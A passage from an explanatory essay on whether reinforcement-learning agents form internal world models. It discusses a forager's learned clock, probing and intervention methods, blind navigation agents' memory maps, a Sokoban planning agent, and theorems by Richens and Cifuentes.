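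Organisms can also be at a disadvantage when their internal clock doesn't match the cycle of their environment. *Circadian Regulation in Diurnal Mammals* describes experiments in which strains of cyanobacteria with faster and slower clocks grew together under light-dark cycles of different lengths. The strain whose period was closest to that of the light cycle always outcompeted the others.

Varied training might help an agent replace an outdated regularity. Li and colleagues trained agents on many mazes, and these agents could settle into a new loop in an unfamiliar maze with their weights frozen. The forager has trained on only one schedule. But varied tasks are not always enough. In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, the agent with a summary memory generally readjusted better than the other agents when the hidden task changed, but in the Key-to-Door task it recovered from only about a third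 of layout changes.

### Changes that nobody seems to have tried

Labash and colleagues do not report tests with irregular cycles. Such a test could follow *Wavelet Predictive Representations for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which defines a setting where the task changes at irregular intervals within an episode and each new task can depend on earlier ones. Each day in the foraging world could similarly last a random number of steps. Small variations in day length would test how well the rhythm corrects itself. Large variations would make a fixed rhythm unreliable, and an agent trained on such days might do better with a counter that restarts at dawn. Li and colleagues also leave non-periodic tasks for later work, and suggest that agents in those tasks may rely on fixed points or chaotic activity instead of cycles.

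Halving or doubling the day-night period would probably take the forager outside its range of entrainment. If day and night each lasted 40 steps, a clock with a 40-step period might complete two cycles per day-night cycle and send the agent home well before dark. If each lasted ten steps, a round trip to the nearest food would leave only two steps to spare, so the score would be a poor measure of timing and the hidden state would be more informative.

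A harder test would use two rhythms at once, with light still following a 40-step cycle but food appearing only during part of a 28-step cycle. The two cycles would line up only every 280 steps, longer than a 160-step training episode, so the agent could not learn the full combined schedule from any one episode. It would need to track both phases in the same hidden state. An experimenter could then shift only one cycle to see whether the network can readjust that rhythm without disturbing the other.

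## Internal models of space and dynamics, and proofs that agents must have them

The forager's rhythm tracks only the time of day. In reinforcement learning, a world model usually means something that predicts the next state from the current state and an action, which a clock cannot do for most of the environment. But some researchers use the term for any internal representation of the world's current state, and a clock might count as one.

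### Does a clock count as a world model?

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, make this looser sense precise. A network observes the world and forms an internal state. It contains a world model if some function g turns that internal state into a simplified description of the world:

g(internal state) = φ(world)

The function φ simplifies the environment, for example by reducing a living room to a robot vacuum cleaner's position on a floor plan. Both φ and g have to be simple. Usually g is a weighted sum of the network's activations, and φ is something a person could describe. A complicated g could do all the modelling itself, so its success would reveal little about the network.

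Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add further conditions to exclude trivial cases. The table applies three of them to the forager.

| Condition | What it requires | The forager's clock |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | No equally simple function gets the description from the input | Met for the current observation, because the light alone does not give the hour |
| Emergent | No equally simple function gets the description from the output | Probably met, because the agent can assign similar values to its actions at different hours |
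| Causal | The description determines some aspect of the output | Likely, but no one has edited the clock to check |

Whether the clock was learned depends on what counts as the input. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg warn that a run of partial observations often already contains the full state of a system. With the daylight signal, for example, weighted sums of the last twenty readings on regular days give the phase exactly, as two coordinates on a circle. A clock driven by the light therefore holds no information that its recent input lacked. But once the light has been on for twenty steps, all twenty readings are 1, and no function of them can give the phase. A rhythm that continues beyond that point meets the condition in a stronger form.

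In permanent day, the clock also becomes inaccurate, because it keeps indicating nights that don't come. The definition covers this case by including local world models, which hold only in some of the situations the network might encounter. The forager's clock would be local to worlds with a cycle of roughly 40 steps.

The definition deliberately leaves out the effects of actions. By this standard, the clock is probably a world model of a single variable.

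### Reading a variable out, and changing it

To find a suitable g, researchers usually train a probe. They record the hidden state h at many moments, along with the variable m they are interested in, and fit

m ≈ w · h + b

where w is a list of weights and b a constant. They then test the probe on recordings it has not seen. For the forager, one probe could predict each of the two coordinates of the phase.

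An accurate probe shows that the information is present in the hidden state, but the network may not use it, because the layers that choose the action may depend on a different part of that state. A large hidden state also makes it more likely that a probe will succeed by accident. One control is to fit the same kind of probe to a network with random weights. This control is especially important when testing whether a network represents time, since Lin and colleagues found units that looked like time cells even in untrained networks.

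A probe also cannot distinguish a counter from a rhythm under normal conditions, because Tomas's sandglass and Ines's restlessness both indicate how close it is to seven o'clock.

Changing the information in the hidden state gives stronger evidence, because the change can alter the action only if the network uses that information. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg describe a network that was learning to predict the next character of product reviews and had a neuron that tracked whether the review was positive. The network wrote negative text when the experimenters fixed this neuron at 0 and positive text when they fixed it at 1. The neuron did not determine each character, so it was only a partial model of what the network was doing.

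An experimenter could similarly advance only the part of the forager's hidden state from which a probe decodes the phase. If the agent still went home at the usual time, the result would be hard to interpret, because the network might hold a second copy of the phase, or the edit might have produced a state that never occurs naturally. Even an early departure would not show that the clock alone determines when the agent leaves. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg note that a network trained on the board game Othello represents the board internally but also relies on various brittle rules of thumb.

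### Maps in the memory of blind agents

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained blind agents to reach a given point in unfamiliar houses, which were simulated copies of real ones. At each step, the agent could move 25 centimetres forward, turn by 10 degrees or stop. It observed only its own position and heading and the coordinates of the goal, and it received reward for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it. Its network had an LSTM memory, which started empty in every episode, and no component designed to hold a map.

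The agents reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes in houses they had not trained in. On a measure that combines success with the directness of the route, they scored 62.9%. A hand-written program that follows walls, and is always given the correct direction to turn, scored 46%. When Wijmans and colleagues limited an agent to its latest observation, it almost never succeeded. Its performance improved as they let it use more of its history, up to about 1,000 steps.

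The agents had no collision sensor, but a linear probe on their memory detected with 98% accuracy whether an agent's last move had caused a collision. Ten of the memory's 3,072 values were enough for 96% accuracy. An agent can infer a collision when it tries to move forward and its position hardly changes.

Wijmans and colleagues tested whether an agent's memory contained a map by giving that memory to a second agent. They trained the second agent to use such memories, then placed it at the first agent's starting point with the memory the first agent had when it reached its goal. The second agent scored 85.0% and often took shortcuts where the first had made detours.

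The 22-point difference overstates what the memory contributed, and 13 points is a fairer measure. Second agents that started with an empty memory, or with one from an untrained network that had travelled the same route, scored around 72%. That was already above the first agent, and about 13 points below the second agents with the transplanted memory. The transplanted memory was equally useful for the journey back from the goal to the start, so it held more than a list of moves.

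Wijmans and colleagues also trained a separate network, called a decoder, to draw a floor plan from the agent's memory. They measured accuracy as the area where the drawn and true plans overlapped, divided by the total area covered by either. Accuracy averaged 32.5% for trained agents and 12.5% for untrained ones. Part of each plan came from what the decoder had learned about how houses look. If an agent had followed one wall, the decoder would often draw a second wall parallel to it.

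The transplant is stronger evidence than the floor plans because it changed behaviour. But the second agent had been trained to exploit the memory, so the experiment shows only that the memory contained usable spatial information and leaves open how the first agent used it. A more direct test would edit the memory of a single doorway and check whether the agent avoids that doorway.

An agent keeps a map without new input by storing it. The agent may need to know where a wall is hundreds of steps after touching it. Since walls do not move, this memory only has to stay the same, whereas a clock has to keep changing. The blind agents also observed their own position throughout, so the experiment did not test what the memory does with no informative input.

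Wijmans and colleagues did not find conclusive evidence of internal maps in agents that could see. They suggest that sight allows easier solutions, so training is less likely to produce a map. In another experiment, a blind agent trained in a single house with fixed coordinates memorised the shortest routes. It succeeded every time in that house but never in a new one.

### Filling the gaps between observations

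Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019), in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, withheld most of the observations during training. At each step, the agent received the real observation with some probability p. Otherwise it received the output of a second network, M:

next observation = M(previous observation, action)

The previous observation could be M's own output, so M often ran on its own output for many steps before a real observation corrected it, much as the bell corrects Ines. Freeman and colleagues trained both networks only to increase reward, with no separate reward for M when its output matched the observation it replaced.

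In one task, the agent had to move a cart so that a hanging pole swung up and stayed balanced. It still solved the task when it saw only 10% of the observations, and succeeded about half the time with 5%. At 10%, a real observation arrives every ten steps on average, and about one gap in eight lasts at least twenty steps.

To test what M had learned, Freeman and colleagues trained a new policy entirely inside it and then used that policy in the real task. The most useful versions of M came from agents that had seen about 3% to 5% of the observations. A policy trained in one of these versions could swing the pole up and balance it briefly. Agents that had seen most of the observations had little need for M, and policies learned little from their versions. None of the models was exact, and in one the pole came to rest at a tilt.

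The models were also incomplete. In a grid with apples to collect and fires to avoid, a typical M predicted the agent's next view well only when the agent moved down or right, which was enough for a good score. For the simpler task of balancing an upright pole, Freeman and colleagues show that a controller designed to stabilise a random model of the pole often works on the real pole too. A successful policy is therefore weak evidence that the model behind it is accurate.

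These agents were not trained to predict, but they had a separate network, M, whose output replaced observations. This encourages prediction in a way that an ordinary LSTM layer does not. Even so, a larger M in the grid task produced output that nobody could interpret, and the policy did almost as well with it. In that case M worked more like an ordinary hidden state.

This experiment comes closest to the persistence test, because M has to keep track of the situation by itself. But M's training included gaps of the same kind, whereas the forager's rhythm continued even though its training had no such gaps. The forager also received a false reading when the experimenters clamped the light, while Freeman and colleagues replaced the missing observation with the model's own estimate.

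Other agents are trained explicitly to predict. Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025), in *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested one on a different timing problem, where food in a patch runs down and the agent has to decide when to leave for the next patch. The reward at the nth step in a patch was 30e^(−0.01n). The best time to leave is when the average reward per step, including travel time, is highest. If the patches are 20 steps apart, that is after about 57 steps. Fonseca and colleagues report that an agent with a learned predictive model came to follow this rule, and that it behaved more like animals than agents without such a model did. The agents also differed in their learning algorithms, so the model may not explain the whole difference. The patch also darkened as its food ran down, so the agent didn't have to keep track of time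 internally.

### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside an agent that had learned the game without any built-in model or search procedure.

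"Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning" used probes to find concepts in an agent's network that a planner would need, and traced how the agent formed plans from them. Changing these plans inside the network changed the agent's behaviour. The plans appeared at the same point in training as the agent began to benefit from extra computation. Its planning resembled a search that works forward from the present position and backward from the goal, exploring several paths at once.

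Of the three studies, this one gives the most direct evidence about what the agent itself uses, because it includes an intervention. Unlike a clock or a map, a plan also contains expectations about what the agent's own pushes will do, and it works only if those expectations are right. The result still doesn't show that the agent has a general model of Sokoban, because the agent might represent the consequences of the moves it is considering without being able to predict those of any other move.

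The Sokoban board stays the same until the agent moves, so any improvement the network makes to its plan before then happens under constant input. This resembles a clamping test, except that a plan should settle once it is good enough, whereas a clock should keep changing.

Bush and colleagues say a broader reason to study such mechanisms is that reinforcement learning now seems to be producing planning and reasoning in language models. Their result doesn't show that language models plan in the same way. There is some evidence that language models can track the state of a described world. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg cite a 2021 experiment in which a language model read about a series of actions in a small, restricted setting, and its activations reflected the resulting situation. But the experiment covered one narrow kind of text and did not isolate the effect of training for reward. One could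 isolate that effect by probing the same language model before and after reinforcement learning and editing the same variable in both versions. A higher score after reinforcement learning would not be enough evidence by itself, because it could come from better responses to familiar situations.

### A theorem about agents with many goals

All three studies had to look inside particular networks. Richens and colleagues instead try to prove that any sufficiently capable agent has learned a world model, whatever its architecture. They use the stricter definition, in which the model approximates the probability P(s′|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s′.

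The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, in which the agent can eventually get from any state to any other and the transition probabilities never change. The agent observes the state fully and has at least two actions. It receives a goal and chooses actions deterministically, based on the goal and the history so far.

Goals can be sequences. "Go to the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher" has two sub-goals, so its depth is 2. Goals can also offer alternatives, as in "fix the machine or find an engineer". The agent does not have to be perfect. For every goal of depth up to n, it has to satisfy

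P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds)

where δ is the failure rate. With δ = 0.2, the agent has to achieve a goal at least 40% of the time if the best possible agent would achieve it half the time.

The proof recovers the probabilities by offering the agent bets. Suppose a button opens a door with a probability of 0.3, and the agent has to go back and press it twenty times. It can aim for either of two outcomes:

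- the door opens at most r times, and the agent's first move is to the left
- the door opens more than r times, and the agent's first move is to the right

The agent's first move reveals which outcome it is betting on. The probability of at most five openings is 42%, and of at most six, 61%, so the best agent goes right for every r up to 5 and left from r = 6. Someone who knows nothing about the door can watch for this switch and estimate the probability that it opens as 6/20, or 0.3.

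An imperfect agent gives a less precise estimate. With δ = 0.5, it may choose the less likely outcome if that outcome is at least half as likely as the other. It could then switch at 5, 6 or 7, and the estimate would be between 0.25 and 0.35. More presses would narrow this range.

In general, Richens and colleagues prove that the error of the estimate is at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

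where P is the true probability. The following values are for P = 0.5, where the bound is largest.

| Depth of goals (n) | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

An agent that does a tenth as well as the best one must still reflect the environment quite accurately if it maintains that performance over very long sequences. Rare events are an exception. For P = 0.001, n = 101 and δ = 0, the error bound is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability, so the agent may encode almost nothing about such an event.

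The bound gives no information when n is 1. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal policy need not reveal anything about the probabilities if the agent has to achieve its goals at the next step.

They also tried the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. At every depth, these agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not strictly apply to them. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, provided the agents did well on average.

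The good regulator theorem of 1970 is often quoted as proof that anything that controls a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that its notion of a model is too weak, since a policy that takes the same action in every state can count as a model.

### Agents that choose at random or see only part of the world

In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (February 2026), Cifuentes removed the theorem's assumptions that the agent chooses its actions deterministically and that it observes the full state.

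If the agent can choose at random, the failure rate δ has to be below one half. An agent that tossed a coin between the two bets would always do at least half as well as the best agent, and we could learn nothing from its choices. When δ is below one half, the agent has to favour the better bet whenever the two are far enough apart. The new error bound is somewhat larger. With 100 attempts and P = 0.5, it is about 0.07 for δ = 0 and 0.12 for δ = 0.4.

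Cifuentes acknowledges that the result for partial observation is stranger. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Such an agent cannot deliberately walk back to the button, but if it moves at random for long enough, it will press the button as many times as the goal requires. It needs knowledge only for its first decision, when it chooses a bet. It can even achieve the goal without being able to tell that it has.

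This works because the goals refer to the true states. If they referred to observations, and all states looked the same, an agent could achieve every achievable goal without knowing anything about the environment's probabilities. The result might also fail if agents were penalised for taking a long time, since wandering at random would no longer be the best strategy.

Cifuentes also assumed less about what the agent can do. His simplest bets have only two alternatives, such as the door opening several times in a row or staying shut several times in a row. With these bets, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than 1/√n.

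### Why an agent with one goal escapes the theorems

Both theorems recover the environment's probabilities from the way an agent's choices change with its goal. The forager has only one goal, so there are no such changes to observe. If an agent has two buttons and always presses the left one, an observer can conclude at most that the left button is no worse than the right one, which is true whether their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.2 and 0.2.

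An agent with one goal can therefore ignore many facts about its world. If it leaves home whenever the light comes on, it does equally well in the morning whether the night lasted 20 steps or 200. It may still have learned how long the night lasts, as the forager seems to have done, but neither theorem requires it to.

Having many goals is not enough to prove that an agent has an internal model either. The blind agents could go to any point in a house, but reaching a single point is a goal of depth 1, for which the error bound of Richens and colleagues is trivial. Wijmans and colleagues could find the maps only by studying the agents' memory.

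### Information in a policy, and information in use

Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses the model, for example to plan. "Encodes" means that someone could work out the model by giving the agent enough goals. An agent could meet this definition without containing anything we would normally call a model.

An agent could look up its first move in a table. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 possible transitions. With 100 attempts per bet, there are 101 bets for each transition, so the table needs about 200,000 entries. A reader could recover all the transition probabilities from it, but no part of the table predicts the next state. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg make the same point about a program that plays noughts and crosses from a table. The program could predict every board perfectly, but calling its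 table a model of the game would not be helpful.

The theorem is still relevant to this agent, because someone, or some training process, had to fill in the table correctly, which takes information about the environment. Richens and colleagues add that a network computes its policy from its activations, so the information must be somewhere in the network. The number of possible goals also grows so fast with depth that no table could hold an answer for each. An agent that handled all of them would presumably need something more compact, and a model is the obvious candidate.

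But the proofs need only a small fraction of those goals. Cifuentes regards this as an improvement, and it does strengthen the theorem, because it means that even a less capable agent must have learned the probabilities. However, it weakens the argument for an internal model, because a table of answers to a few simple bets is much more feasible than a table for every goal.

An agent can therefore meet either definition without meeting the other. It could pass the test of Richens and colleagues even if no simple function of its hidden state gives the state of the world. The forager could pass the test of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, because a probe can read its clock, even if its policy reveals very little about the environment's transitions.

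Richens and colleagues object to experiments that edit a network's internal state, because researchers who expect the agent to respond sensibly to an altered world state may already be assuming that it has a causal model. That would make the argument circular. The circularity seems avoidable as long as the experiment can fail. If someone advances the forager's clock by ten steps, the agent might head home ten steps early, ignore the change, or wander aimlessly. Only the first outcome would support the claim that the agent uses the clock to decide when to go home.
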